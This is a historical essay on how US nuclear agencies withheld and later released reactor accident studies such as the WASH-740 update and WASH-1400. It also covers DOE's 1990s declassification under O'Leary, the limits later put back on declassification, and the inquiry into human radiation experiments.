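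The commissioners heard about the problem only on 17 March, after the industry had read the drafts. They leaned towards Vann's proposal to send the Joint Committee a short letter. A week later John Palfrey, a lawyer who had helped write an influential report in favour of the original indemnity scheme, objected. He argued that by considering reactors in cities while asking Congress to keep insuring them, the AEC was in effect saying that the risk was "small enough to impose on large populations" but too large for the companies that made and ran the reactors. It would "look still worse", he said, if the AEC also held back the Brookhaven reports.

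The commissioners considered a long version and a short version, neither of which included the damage estimates. They decided to replace the study with a two-page letter that had less information than either. Chairman Glenn Seaborg showed a draft of the letter to Holifield, who had requested the study, and Holifield approved it. Seaborg sent the letter to the Joint Committee on 18 June 1965. He wrote that major accidents had become even less likely but that their consequences could be greater, and that both points strengthened the case for extending Price-Anderson. Congress extended the Act later that year.

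The AEC also tried to hide the existence of the drafts. When Brookhaven scientists admitted to reporters from the trade journal *Nucleonics* that there was a study, Ramey telephoned the editors and persuaded them to print nothing about it. That spring the AEC had reached an informal truce with the coal lobby. AEC officials would stop criticising coal plants for air pollution, and the lobby would stop attacking nuclear power on safety. Walker could not establish whether the AEC had the study in mind when it agreed to this. The truce did remove the opponent that officials most expected to ask for the study, and it made both industries' hazards less likely to come up in public.

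In August David Pesonen, who had led the campaign against a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, asked Palfrey for a copy of the new study, which Palfrey had mentioned in a speech the previous December. Palfrey sent him Seaborg's letter. When Pesonen pressed him, Palfrey acknowledged that the AEC had looked again at its earlier findings but wrote that "no new report is in existence or contemplated". Beck had told his steering committee that the update had "not in fact, been completed", which was technically true. Palfrey had wanted to publish the study, but after losing that argument he gave Pesonen the misleading answer. In October Pesonen wrote in *The Nation* that the AEC appeared to have abandoned or suppressed the report, and the AEC repeated its denial to people who asked about his article.

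### How the papers came out

No account of the update mentions a security classification, and Wellock writes that it was "not secret". Officials kept it out of circulation even though it was unclassified, as they had the Air Force's conclusions on whole-body radiation in 1951. After the Supreme Court's ruling in *EPA v. Mink*, a threat to sue for the drafts in 1973 would have had little force if the AEC had stamped them Secret.

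Before then the AEC had turned down requests from anti-nuclear groups and from Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska. It promised Gravel an entirely new study in place of the old one. Early in 1971 it assigned the work to a few people with a budget of about $200,000, and they made no progress.

Accounts of the eventual release differ:

| Account | How the update came out |
|---|---|
| Wellock (2021) | Myron Cherry, a lawyer for anti-nuclear groups, threatened a lawsuit, and AEC leaders decided they had to release it |
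| Ford (2022) | The AEC made it available in 1973 after Cherry demanded it |
| Nuclear Monitor (2007) | The Union of Concerned Scientists forced publication with a FOIA request in 1973 |
| Boulton (1978) | An anonymous insider threw a copy through Daniel Ford's office window |
| Lochbaum (2017) | Someone leaked WASH-740 to the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1973 |

Wellock had the agency's records. Ford, who wrote *How Safe Are Nuclear Power Plants?* (2022), was a participant. He ran the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the AEC, from 1972 to 1979. Their accounts agree about Cherry and are compatible with a FOIA request by the union, because Ford and Cherry worked together and requesters usually apply pressure by threatening to sue.

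The leak is less certain. *Nuclear cover-up* (Boulton, 1978) tells the story alongside news of a British television drama about Ford and Cherry. It also wrongly claims that the authorities then stopped licensing reactors in America. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2017), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, identifies the wrong document, because WASH-740 itself had been public since 1957. Yet a leak is plausible. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Ford, 2019) opens with a critic recalling a visit to Oak Ridge and the AEC's reactor testing station, and astonishment at how many people there disagreed with the official position. An insider may have shown Ford the update before Cherry obtained it formally, though Ford's 2022 account does not mention this.

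The AEC probably released a file of working papers rather than a finished report. Grossman (1980), a journalist's request to the NRC for an April 1965 letter from the Battelle Memorial Institute to Szawlewicz, identifies the letter as "Document 136" of the WASH-740 update. If the release was such a file, the public received more than the AEC had ever planned to publish. Brookhaven had removed the death estimates from its draft and Beck had proposed a summary in general terms, but the estimate of 45,000 deaths and the comparison with Pennsylvania became public.

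### What the eight-year delay cost

The study was released eight years after Seaborg's letter. Thanks to Pesonen, its existence was public for most of that time, but he had never seen its figures and could not report them. Outside engineers therefore could not check the study's assumptions or dispute its damage estimates.

Walker thinks that by withholding the update, the AEC "did not deprive scientists or engineers of vital new insights". The update had better computer analyses of how radioactivity would spread, but in his view it established only the obvious fact that a large reactor would do more harm than a small one if every safety system failed. He still judges the decision to withhold it "inept as well as ill-advised", because the AEC had consulted the industry while misleading the public, and had given its opponents an emotional issue.

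In 1965 the industry objected that Brookhaven's assumptions were so unrealistic that the results meant nothing. Later accidents give this some support. Ford, a critic of the industry, reports the physicist Frank von Hippel's observation that the containment buildings helped at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011. The Fukushima buildings leaked, but they reduced the release and gave more than 100,000 people time to leave. Three reactors melted down there without causing anything like the immediate deaths Brookhaven had estimated. But von Hippel and others have calculated that a fire in a pool of spent fuel, which the plant narrowly avoided, could have made the release a hundred times larger.

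But within about a year of Seaborg's letter, the assumption that the containment would fail looked much less far-fetched. In 1966 experts reviewing large reactors planned for Dresden, in Illinois, and Indian Point, in New York, recognised that a molten core might melt through the reactor vessel and breach the containment. The problem became known as the "China syndrome", after engineers' joke that the core would keep going until it reached China. Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, later wrote that after this "we could no longer argue" that damage on the scale of WASH-740 was impossible. The AEC decided to depend more on emergency cooling to stop the core from melting. Downes had told the industry's committee in January 1965 that everything would depend on such equipment. Had the AEC published the update, outsiders could have asked how well the emergency cooling worked before the AEC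 approved a generation of reactors that relied on it. The AEC did not open public hearings on emergency cooling until January 1972.

Walker's verdict also leaves out Beck's section on probability. The warning there about cracked and corroded parts was based on operating plants and did not depend on Brookhaven's worst case. Engineers at those plants may have known about these faults, but a town considering a new reactor had no similar summary of them.

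The AEC went on licensing reactors during these years, and by 1971 its regulatory staff had dozens of applications. By late 1974 two reactors stood at Nine Mile Point on Lake Ontario, about eight miles from Oswego in upstate New York, and the Niagara Mohawk Power Corporation planned a third. On 10 November the *New York Times* reported that the AEC had suppressed information about possible accidents. The next day Caplan (1974), the president of a local group called Ecology Action, wrote to the AEC's director of regulation, asking him to rescind the provisional operating licence for one of the reactors, FitzPatrick. She also asked for public hearings on the revised WASH-740 before the AEC gave Niagara Mohawk a permanent licence for its first reactor and a construction permit for its second. She wanted the hearings in the Oswego area so that "the people at risk" could take part.

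Her letter came more than a year after the AEC released the papers, which suggests that release alone did not bring the findings to the people living near the plants. By then the companies had spent their money, and she had to ask the AEC to reopen decisions it had made. She wrote about three reactors, and all three went on to operate.

It is unclear whether earlier publication would have changed such decisions. Samuel Jensch, who chaired the board that licensed Indian Point, later wrote that many plants might have been denied licences if the government had been open about its internal concerns. Ford quotes him in connection with another suppressed document, a draft warning from the AEC's safety advisers that future reactors would be suitable only for remote sites unless emergency cooling improved, so his remark doesn't show what effect the Brookhaven update would have had. But it does come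 from someone who made licensing decisions, and it supports the critics' larger complaint that senior AEC officials suppressed their own scientists' warnings while licensing ever larger plants. Ford makes this argument in *The cult of the atom*, using material from hundreds of FOIA requests. However, utilities had kept ordering reactors even though WASH-740, which was already public, contained frightening figures of its own.

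### The Reactor Safety Study

The disclosure of the update helped produce a much better study of the same question. By 1972 the AEC was under pressure. A federal court had ordered it to consider a wider range of hazards in its environmental reviews, and the new Environmental Protection Agency wanted to know why those reviews left out the worst accidents. At the hearings on emergency cooling, opponents accused the AEC of stifling a dissenting staff member. In March the AEC approached Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about a study that would estimate the consequences and probability of major accidents.

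Rasmussen proposed using fault trees, diagrams that missile engineers had developed in the early 1960s. An analyst starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works back through every combination of broken pumps, valves and power supplies that could cause it. The analyst then combines the failure rates of the parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100 attempts, they will fail together once in 10,000. But if both draw power from the same cable, damage to the cable stops both, and the true risk may be far higher. The method let analysts estimate the chance of an accident that had never occurred, provided that they thought of the important combinations and had good data on the parts.

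The AEC's general manager hoped Rasmussen's study would "bury WASH-740". Ramey, who remembered the update, doubted that the study should estimate casualties. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. He gave way at the end of May 1973, after Cherry's threat had convinced the AEC that the old papers would become public. Rasmussen had roughly estimated that a core-melt accident with serious health consequences had a one-in-a-million chance, and that an accident causing 1,400 early deaths would happen once in ten billion years. According to Wellock, this was "more judgment than method", because Rasmussen had done little of the fault-tree work. In September, after the update had been made public, Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that WASH-740's upper limits were "far from reality" and that his own report would be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power.

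The analysis surprised him. The draft report, WASH-1400 or the *Reactor Safety Study*, appeared in August 1974 and put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year, nearly sixty times the figure AEC officials had long repeated. It still gave low estimates for the harm to the public. Most of the risk came from events that had seemed minor, such as small leaks of cooling water, operator errors, and single faults that disabled several systems at once.

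The NRC, which had replaced the AEC as regulator, published the final version in October 1975. Its executive summary compared reactor accidents with familiar risks and claimed that a person was more likely to be hit by a meteorite than harmed by a reactor accident. The comparison set well-measured risks beside very uncertain ones. Stephen Hanauer, the technical adviser who had recruited Rasmussen, had written in May that "you can make probabilistic numbers prove anything".

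This time outsiders could read the work and criticise it. In July 1975 Physics Today reported on a separate review of reactor safety by physicists led by Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara. The AEC and the National Science Foundation paid for the review. The physicists found no reason for substantial short-term concern, but thought that a major accident would probably do more harm to health than people had supposed. In 1977 Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists published a critique arguing that Rasmussen had probably underestimated both the likelihood and the consequences of accidents.

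The NRC asked Lewis to examine WASH-1400. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, his panel praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible" and objected to the "soothing tones" of the summary. The panel also found that WASH-1400 had understated its uncertainty and had inadequate peer review. In a policy statement that a Nuclear Regulatory Commission library record (2024) dates to 18 January 1979, the NRC disavowed the executive summary and said it did not regard the overall estimate of accident risk as reliable. It did not reject the fault-tree method, but Tom Murley, who had worked on the study, recalled "a chilling effect on the staff".

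Just over two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of cooling water, which the operators made worse. WASH-1400 had identified small losses of cooling water and operator error as major sources of risk. The commissions that investigated the accident recommended using risk assessment more, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important in licensing and in deciding what to inspect.

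The method regained acceptance, but some of its estimates remain in doubt. According to Ford's summary of *Safe Enough?*, Wellock's 2021 book on nuclear accident risk, the world's reactors have had five core-damage accidents in about 14,000 reactor-years: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the three at Fukushima. That is roughly one per 2,800 reactor-years, about six times the rate in WASH-1400. The comparison is rough because Chernobyl was a very different design and one tsunami caused all three failures at Fukushima. Regulators and companies also still disagree about risk. Lochbaum compared their risk estimates for ten serious safety violations that the NRC had identified since 2000, and found that the industry's averaged about 13 percent of the NRC's.

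The NRC also did not immediately release CRAC-2, a new study of accident consequences that Sandia National Laboratory finished in 1981. By Nuclear Monitor's account, the study put early deaths from the worst accident as high as 100,000. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Congressman Ed Markey obtained the findings in 1982.

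## What the Department of Energy opened from 1993, and what was closed again

Outsiders had to press the government for both the WASH-740 update and CRAC-2. The Department of Energy (DOE) later began opening its own files on a much larger scale. On 7 December 1993 Hazel O'Leary, President Clinton's energy secretary, announced the Openness Initiative and what she called the largest declassification in the department's history.

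The idea predated O'Leary's appointment. *Openness* (1993), the text of her speech, credits an August 1992 study in which DOE's classification staff concluded that much secret information no longer needed protection. DOE also had a practical interest in the change. In a 1992 survey of public trust in its handling of waste and contaminated sites, only Congress scored lower than DOE headquarters. In a guide to the initiative, the Department of Energy (1997) wrote that without public trust it might lose its essential missions.

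### The announcement of December 1993

O'Leary began by disclosing that the United States had carried out 204 unannounced underground nuclear tests in Nevada between 1963 and 1990. These were about a fifth of the 1,051 tests it had conducted since 1945; the total of 925 in her speech covers Nevada alone. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Reveals 204 Nuclear Tests, Plutonium Exposure*, 34 of the secret tests released radiation into the atmosphere. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Energy Dept. releases formerly secret records* (1993) gives the number as 36 and adds that the releases apparently did no lasting damage.

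O'Leary said officials had kept these tests secret to prevent the Soviet Union from learning of and monitoring them. But outsiders had already detected 111 of the 204 through seismic monitoring and other means, according to Norris and Cochran (1994) in *United States Nuclear Tests*, who credit a close study of the seismic record by Riley Geary of the California Institute of Technology. The Soviet Union had seismic stations too and probably knew of many of the same explosions. The secrecy may therefore have hidden the tests better from Americans living downwind than from Soviet intelligence. The other 93 tests had gone undetected, and the Los Angeles Times reported that arms control experts now doubted whether anyone could verify a worldwide test ban.

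O'Leary also disclosed that the department and its predecessors had produced about 89 metric tons of plutonium for weapons between 1945 and 1988, and that DOE's sites still held 33.5 metric tons. She warned that the second figure might change as clean-up crews found more. She released the total amount of mercury that the Y-12 weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had used.

Some of what O'Leary discussed that day had never been secret. A team of about sixty people had just surveyed the spent reactor fuel at DOE's weapons sites, some of which sat in rusting pools meant to hold fuel for less than two years. Each site had known about its own fuel, but O'Leary found no sign that anyone had ever combined the information. She also discussed about 800 radiation experiments on people, including the plutonium injections. DOE later noted that little about these experiments was classified, and that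 the difficulty had been finding the papers among 3.2 million cubic feet of records.

O'Leary openly listed what she had not released, including the stock of highly enriched uranium, the size of the nuclear arsenal, and the amount of plutonium each of the two production sites had made each year. She acknowledged that the annual figures would help people who had worked at or lived near those sites understand their exposure.

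### Hazards, arsenals and other subjects

DOE announced further releases at press conferences in June 1994, February 1996, and January and December 1997. Some of the information helped outsiders assess dangers to health or the environment, while other information mainly concerned the arsenal, arms control or research.

| Made public | Information | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| December 1993 | Plutonium held at each site | Hazard: residents could judge what was stored near them |
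| December 1993 | Mercury used at Oak Ridge | Hazard: a baseline for pollution and health studies |
| December 1993 | Most results of research on laser-type fusion | Energy research |
| June 1994 | Production and stocks of highly enriched uranium | Arms control and disposal of surplus material |
| June 1994 | Size of the weapons stockpile up to 1961 | History and policy |
| 1996 | A fifty-year account of US plutonium, including losses to waste | Both hazard and policy |
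| By January 1997 | Yields (explosive force) of all Pacific tests | Hazard: estimates of radioactivity put into the air |
| By January 1997 | Total radioactive material left underground by Nevada tests | Hazard: estimates of what might contaminate groundwater |
| December 1997 | 270,000 pages from the Hanford plutonium works | Mainly hazard and history |

The mercury figure shows how useful a single total can be. Y-12 had used mercury to enrich lithium for weapons. If analysts know how much mercury a plant used and how much was left, they can calculate how much is missing, even if nobody measured the losses at the time. DOE believed about 750,000 pounds had escaped, much of it into a creek beside the plant. (O'Leary's speech gives the figure as three-quarters of a million tons, which is two thousand times too high.) But the total could not show where all the mercury had gone, and O'Leary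 said DOE lacked the data to be certain of other releases.

Scientists also need to know the yield, or explosive force, of each test to estimate past fallout. A yield alone can mislead, because fusion adds to a bomb's force but produces far less fallout than fission. In December 1997 DOE and the Defense Department released the yields of eleven tests from Plowshare, a programme to develop nuclear explosives for jobs such as digging canals. Three of the eleven had leaked radioactivity. DOE's *Openness Press Conference Fact Sheets* (1997) suggest that the yields might give people near the test sites more confidence in estimates of local contamination.

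The Hanford papers released on the same day went beyond totals and recorded what officials had known and considered. One report, from September 1953, analysed radioactive particles found outside the site in greater amounts than expected. Another, from 1962, compared the cost of an artificial lake for contaminated water with that of continuing to discharge the water directly into the Columbia River, and recommended against the lake. A third contained answers that Hanford's managers had drafted in 1954 in case reporters asked about particles falling on nearby communities. If the public first saw these papers in 1997, they were disclosed 44, 35 and 43 years after they were written.

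DOE said it had kept many of the Hanford papers secret because they would have helped readers estimate the plant's plutonium output. That reason no longer applied once O'Leary released the total. Declassifying information about the arsenal could therefore open records about hazards, and the two kinds of information are hard to separate completely.

The June 1994 releases mostly concerned weapons. *U.S. Weapon-Grade Uranium Production Tops Estimates* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reported that the United States had produced 994 metric tons of highly enriched uranium, against outside estimates of about 700. DOE announced 119 declassification decisions on the day of the releases, according to *DOE Hears Calls for Openness Loud and Clear*, a bulletin from the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned against excessive secrecy. The bulletin estimated that DOE had made about as many such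 decisions in a year as in the previous fifty years. But the Defense Department blocked disclosure of the current size of the arsenal, and other agencies did not follow DOE's example. The White House was still delaying the release of 28 million pages from the Second World War.

Most of what is known about how outsiders used these releases comes from DOE, which had reason to praise its own programme. Its accounts are better evidence of what outsiders could calculate from the figures than of what they did with them.

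### From a decision to a readable document

O'Leary could make a number public in a speech, but opening the documents behind it took several more steps. DOE first had to decide that a topic was no longer secret and change its classification guides, which numbered more than 50 at headquarters and about 800 at individual sites. A reviewer then had to read each document line by line for other secrets, and a second reviewer normally checked the result. Finally, someone had to list the document and put it where the public could find it.

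Reading the documents caused most of the delay. DOE usually classified a whole document at the level of its most sensitive passage and did not mark which passages were secret, so a reviewer could not just remove the secret ones. In December 1993 O'Leary spoke of 32 million pages awaiting review. By 1995 the estimate had risen to about 280 million.

The National Academies' *Declassifying Documents*, a chapter of their 1995 review, includes the figures behind the estimate of almost 9,000 person-years for reading them all. An experienced reviewer could read about 200 pages a day, and the review committee assumed that the second reader would work twice as fast. At 240 working days a year, the sum is:

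- first reading: 280 million ÷ (200 × 240) ≈ 5,830 person-years
- second reading: 280 million ÷ (400 × 240) ≈ 2,920 person-years

The total is about 8,750 person-years. At $100,000 per person per year, the committee put the cost at $900 million, or roughly nine years of DOE's direct spending on its classification system. About 200 people then had authority to declassify documents, and they would have needed 44 years to finish if they worked on nothing else.

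DOE's actual pace was similar. In the 1996 fiscal year it reviewed about 6.2 million pages. At that rate, the backlog would take 45 years to review. It declassified 3.5 million of those pages or confirmed that they were not secret.

It is less clear whether the backlog was growing. In 1995 the National Academies heard that DOE was creating classified documents faster than it released old ones, and a congressional committee later made the same complaint. DOE replied in December 1996 that it had counted some new documents twice and left out 1.7 million pages about weapons tests that it had cleared in 1994. By its corrected figures, it had declassified more than it classified for three years running. These figures should be treated with some caution, because DOE was defending its budget and had estimated its new pages by assuming ten to a document. DOE also warned that a shortage of funds would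 slow declassification in 1997.

Reviewers could also reach very different conclusions about the same material. Glenn Seaborg had chaired the AEC when it withheld the WASH-740 update, and reviewers later made about a thousand classification decisions on his personal journals. One passage they classified described him taking his children trick-or-treating. Some officials, however, said that Seaborg had broken the rules for protecting secret information.

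Declassified documents were hard to find because DOE had no master index of its historical records, not even a list of titles. It created OpenNet, an online catalogue that described more than 325,000 documents by the end of 1997. Most entries were only summaries, so readers had to write to the place that held the original. The 270,000 Hanford pages roughly doubled the number of declassified pages readable on OpenNet, but DOE had cleared several times as many in 1996 alone.

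To speed up reviews, a National Academies committee suggested sorting documents by how likely they were to contain secrets and starting with those least likely to, which Hanford was already doing with some success. The committee also wanted DOE to try artificial intelligence for this sorting, but warned that scanning old and handwritten papers might use up the time saved.

The National Academies' chapter *Issues in Classification Policy* made a bolder proposal, which was to publish summaries of important facts before anyone had reviewed the documents. If outsiders doubted a summary, an advisory board could check it against the secret originals. The public would have had an answer in months instead of decades, but would have had to trust the board. The committee accepted that historians would still want to see the files, and that the Freedom of Information Act required DOE to produce documents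 as well as facts.

### The policy review of 1995–97

DOE could also reduce the work by classifying less information. In February 1995 it asked Albert Narath to lead a review of everything it classified. DOE's *Report of the Fundamental Classification Policy Review Group* (1997) recommended declassifying 62 topics and protecting 137 others more strictly. The group wanted officials to classify information about health, safety and the environment only when national security clearly outweighed the public's need to know.

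Narath's group explained that officials had classified production rates to hide the number of weapons, and had then classified the power levels of reactors, the amounts of material entering plants, and even some costs to hide production rates. The group concluded that this had restricted public discussion of health and safety. Officials had also classified the presence of some materials at particular sites, which made it difficult for those sites to report and dispose of their waste.

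The group thought some health questions should not be fully open. Nuclear warheads give off some radiation, and sailors may work or sleep close to them. DOE allowed publication of a single upper-limit dose for a given distance, but not of how the dose varied around the weapon, because an expert could use this to work out which way the warhead was pointing. The upper limit is enough to judge the greatest risk to a sailor. This is a rare example of a rule that protected a design secret while still letting people know about the danger.

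DOE could also restrict papers that it had already declassified. Since 1981 it had been able to mark some material "Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information" and withhold it from the public. Congress had created the label mainly to keep building plans and security measures from terrorists, but officials began using it more widely. In the 1950s the AEC had declassified nearly everything about extracting plutonium from used fuel. DOE later applied the new label to improvements in the process, and Narath's group found that this sometimes stopped engineers from sharing methods of cleaning up contamination. The group estimated that using the label only for its original purpose would reduce the number of labeled documents by 80 percent.

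Narath's group also wanted Congress to end the "born classified" rule. In exchange, it asked for clear authority to reclassify information. DOE's lawyers had traditionally read the Atomic Energy Act as making most declassification irreversible, and the group thought this made officials timid. Declassifying something by mistake could do permanent damage, but officials would probably never hear about information they had wrongly kept classified.

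The group published a draft in February 1996, but DOE and the Defense Department did not agree on what to do with its proposals until December 1997. They accepted about 70 areas for declassification. DOE then had to rewrite its guides before anyone could apply the changes to a document. On the day of the agreement, DOE also adopted its first formal regulation on nuclear secrecy. DOE said the aim was to make it hard for a later secretary to abandon openness.

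### Did the releases help weapons programmes abroad?

Opposition began within days of O'Leary's speech. The columnist Frank Gaffney compared her announcement to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor because she had spoken on its anniversary. In 1996 Caspar Weinberger, a former defence secretary, told Congress he was concerned about "unilateral and wholesale declassifying of vital nuclear information". Schwartz (1996), in *Hazel O'Leary Does Us a Favor by Declassifying Data*, replied that DOE had chosen the information selectively and had the Defense Department's approval.

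The argument became much fiercer in 1999, when a congressional committee alleged that China had stolen American nuclear secrets. CBS News reported that declassified data might also have helped India and Pakistan, which had both tested weapons in 1998. India had first exploded a nuclear device in 1974, nearly twenty years before O'Leary's first release, so any help would have been with improving weapons. Bill Richardson, by then the energy secretary, said he was slowing declassification to make sure nothing DOE released could harm national security.

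Some of the accusations were false. Representative Curt Weldon repeatedly told the House that the administration had leaked the design of the W-87 warhead to a news magazine. In *Openness and Secrecy at the Department of Energy*, Aftergood (2000) traced the magazine's picture of the warhead to an artist who had used public information from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group. Steven Aftergood worked for the Federation of American Scientists and supported the initiative, but the evidence on this point is clear because the environmental group confirmed that it had supplied the information and the magazine had credited it.

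The critics' better argument was that a country or terrorist group making its first bomb might find an old, simple design more useful than a modern one. The Soviet Union had no use for an American design from the 1950s, because it could build better weapons itself. The National Academies, which favoured more openness, accepted that the end of the Cold War had made some old information more sensitive. Richardson's staff added that official documents can confirm what a foreign scientist has only read elsewhere, and that several harmless pieces of information may reveal something important when combined.

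This argument applies to designs and production methods, and O'Leary had tried to keep those secret. She withheld about a fifth of the fusion research because it might help someone build a weapon. When DOE released more details of a test using plutonium from civilian-type reactor fuel, it withheld the exact yield for the same reason, according to its *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*. By contrast, the quantity of mercury in a Tennessee creek does not help anyone build a bomb, and the National Academies thought stockpile totals would be of no use to a country trying to build its first few weapons.

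Supporters also argued that openness had encouraged other countries to disclose more. In 1996 Russia published a list of 715 Soviet nuclear explosions in almost the same format as DOE's list, and its atomic energy minister remarked on the similarity. DOE acknowledged that Russia might have become more open anyway as Cold War tensions eased, but the similar format makes some American influence likely.

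### The orders to search the files again

The more serious risk was that a large release would include nuclear secrets by accident. Clinton's 1995 order automatically opened most historically valuable records after 25 years. It did not cover Restricted Data, but DOE found such data in files that other agencies had marked as ordinary national security papers. An archivist who opened a box of old military correspondence could release a nuclear secret without recognising it.

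Government officials disagreed about how to respond. Kenneth Baker of DOE wrote that highly sensitive nuclear data had already reached the public, and called this a great risk to national security. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises secrecy across the executive branch, pointed out that agencies had declassified more than 300 million pages over 25 years, mostly without reading each one, and that nobody had found evidence of harm. John Carlin, head of the National Archives, warned that inspecting every file would be impossibly expensive.

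Congress sided with Baker and in 1998 passed Public Law 105-261, which required a plan to prevent such accidents. Officials now had to review records page by page for nuclear weapons data unless they had found a set of files "highly unlikely" to contain any. In 1999 Public Law 106-65 extended the requirement to records that agencies had already declassified under Clinton's order. Senator Trent Lott presented the second law as a response to O'Leary's releases, but Aftergood noted that it did not apply to them.

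By late 1998 agencies had declassified about 600 million pages under the order. At the National Academies' rates, having two people read every page in turn would have taken nearly 19,000 person-years and cost about $1.9 billion. The actual work was much smaller because files unlikely to contain nuclear data were exempt, but reviewers assigned to old releases could not work on the backlog.

Richardson reported to Congress that DOE had so far found several documents in which agencies had inadvertently released nuclear weapons information. He had compelling evidence of a compromise in only one case, in which a researcher had obtained and used the information. That information concerned the deployment of American nuclear weapons in a foreign country in the early 1950s, not how to design or build them.

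Aftergood concluded that the releases appeared to have had no effect on the spread of nuclear weapons. That is probably right for the documents in Richardson's report, but the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a foreign weapons laboratory that used a secret document would not tell anyone, while an American historian would cite it in a book. The known cases support only the narrower conclusion that mistakes happened and that, in the one case with compelling evidence, the information was about history and diplomacy.

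The new rules also affected hazard records, whose release few critics had opposed. Health and safety papers were often filed with weapons papers, so they had to wait for the same reviewers. Harvard's Belfer Center reported that speakers at a meeting on nuclear secrecy after the China investigations generally agreed that the spying allegations had all but halted progress. O'Leary had renamed DOE's Office of Classification the Office of Declassification in 1993, and Richardson later renamed it the Office of Nuclear and National Security Information.

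### Withdrawals after 2001 and the present rules

After the September 2001 attacks, officials delayed or ended several declassification projects. They also took many records of the human radiation experiments off the internet, where they had been public since the 1990s.

In early 2006 the public learned that agencies had also been removing papers from the open shelves of the National Archives. The historian Matthew Aid had noticed that documents he had copied there years before were no longer available. The Information Security Oversight Office audited the withdrawals and reported in April that agencies had removed at least 25,315 records since 1995. In a sample of 1,353, the auditors judged that most withdrawals were justified, but that 24 percent of the records clearly did not qualify for secrecy and another 12 percent were doubtful.

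The audit shows that release was not always final, but it covered records of many kinds and does not show how many were about nuclear hazards. A historian who had copied a document before it was withdrawn could still quote it, but later historians had no way to check the quotation.

The government continued to release some information. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), the Obama administration published the current size of the nuclear arsenal for the first time in 2010. The Defense Department had stopped O'Leary from doing so sixteen years earlier. DOE also updated its history of American plutonium in 2012.

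The 1998 restrictions outlasted the dispute that produced them. DOE was still checking records under Public Law 105-261 in early 2017, and a June 2025 copy of the U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* contains the basic rule of page-by-page review.

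## The inquiry into human radiation experiments, 1994-95

The experiments on people that O'Leary discussed in December 1993 had already been made public several times. A newsletter reported the plutonium injections in 1976. In 1981 the magazine *Mother Jones* ran an article by Howard Rosenberg, a journalist who had used FOIA to investigate radiation experiments. According to *Peeling Back the Veil, One Inch at a Time*, a popular history article from All That's Interesting, a House committee then held an inquiry under Al Gore and called the experiments "satisfactory, but not perfect".

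### The House report of 1986

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs* (1986) had far more detail. The staff of an energy subcommittee wrote it from papers that DOE supplied. Richard Ottinger, the subcommittee's chairman, had asked the department for a list of human experiments that it and its predecessors had funded. DOE sent fact sheets with each experiment's title, sponsor, purpose and any known medical follow-up. Edward Markey, who became chairman in January 1985, asked for more information at least four times.

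The report describes 31 experiments that exposed about 695 people to radiation, with little or no medical benefit to them. Many subjects took part willingly. Others were prisoners, elderly people or dying patients, and for some the staff found no evidence of informed consent. The highest doses were 98 times the recognised "body burden", the amount of a radioactive substance that experts then thought a person could safely carry.

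The staff urged DOE to find the subjects, check their long-term health and compensate them for any damage. DOE refused in February 1987. It saw no scientific reason to expect harm in anyone it was not already monitoring, so it saw no need for further follow-up or a new compensation law.

The report failed despite publicity. The Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Exposure Tests Used Humans* covered its findings and quoted Markey's letter telling the energy secretary that the experiments "shock the conscience". But the staff could only make recommendations, and their report, written for discussion, did not commit even the other members of the committee. Existing law made it very hard for the subjects to win damages, and the subcommittee wanted DOE's help in drafting a better law. Markey and other critics thought the department ignored them partly because the findings might have threatened the Reagan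 administration's nuclear build-up.

The report also identified experiments by DOE's category and number, and did not name the subjects. A family reading about a hospital patient in Rochester would have had little chance of recognising a relative.

### The naming of the plutonium patients

In November 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* published a series by the reporter Eileen Welsome about the eighteen people whom doctors had injected with plutonium. Official papers listed them under codes such as HP-12. Welsome identified some of them and printed their names.

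The 1986 report already contained most of the basic facts about the injections, which it listed first among the worst cases. Once the patients' names were public, reporters could ask their families what the doctors had told them, and other people could start to wonder about their own hospital stays. DOE opened a telephone line for anyone who thought they had been a subject, and it received up to 700 calls an hour. Five congressional committees began inquiries.

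Welsome's articles gave O'Leary and President Clinton a reason to act, but other conditions also contributed to the inquiry. The Cold War had ended, and O'Leary, unlike her predecessor in 1987, thought the government should probably compensate people it had wronged. She could open DOE's files, and Clinton could direct the other agencies to do the same. Nobody can tell what the same articles would have achieved in 1986.

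### The committee and its access to the files

Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) on 15 January 1994. Its fourteen members were private citizens. Thirteen were experts in fields such as bioethics, nuclear medicine, epidemiology, history and law, and one represented the general public. Ruth Faden, a bioethicist at Johns Hopkins University, chaired the committee.

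The president asked the committee to investigate experiments on people between 1944, when officials planned the first one of interest, and 1974, when the Department of Health, Education and Welfare adopted rules for research on human subjects. He also asked it to examine cases in which the government had deliberately released radiation into the environment, identify standards for judging the experiments and releases, and recommend ways to prevent a repetition.

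ACHRE's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* describes the members' decisions about what to investigate and conclude as entirely their own. However, the committee reported to a working group of cabinet members and agency heads that included the secretaries of energy and defence. The departments whose past conduct the committee was judging would therefore help decide what to do about its recommendations.

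Clinton directed every agency involved to give the committee any relevant document, secret or not. Markey's staff had worked from fact sheets that DOE wrote for them, but the committee's staff could read memoranda from the time of the experiments. Agencies declassified some of the most important memoranda at the committee's request. The committee also held sixteen public meetings, heard more than 200 witnesses, and interviewed eminent physicians about how they and their colleagues had done research in the 1940s and 1950s.

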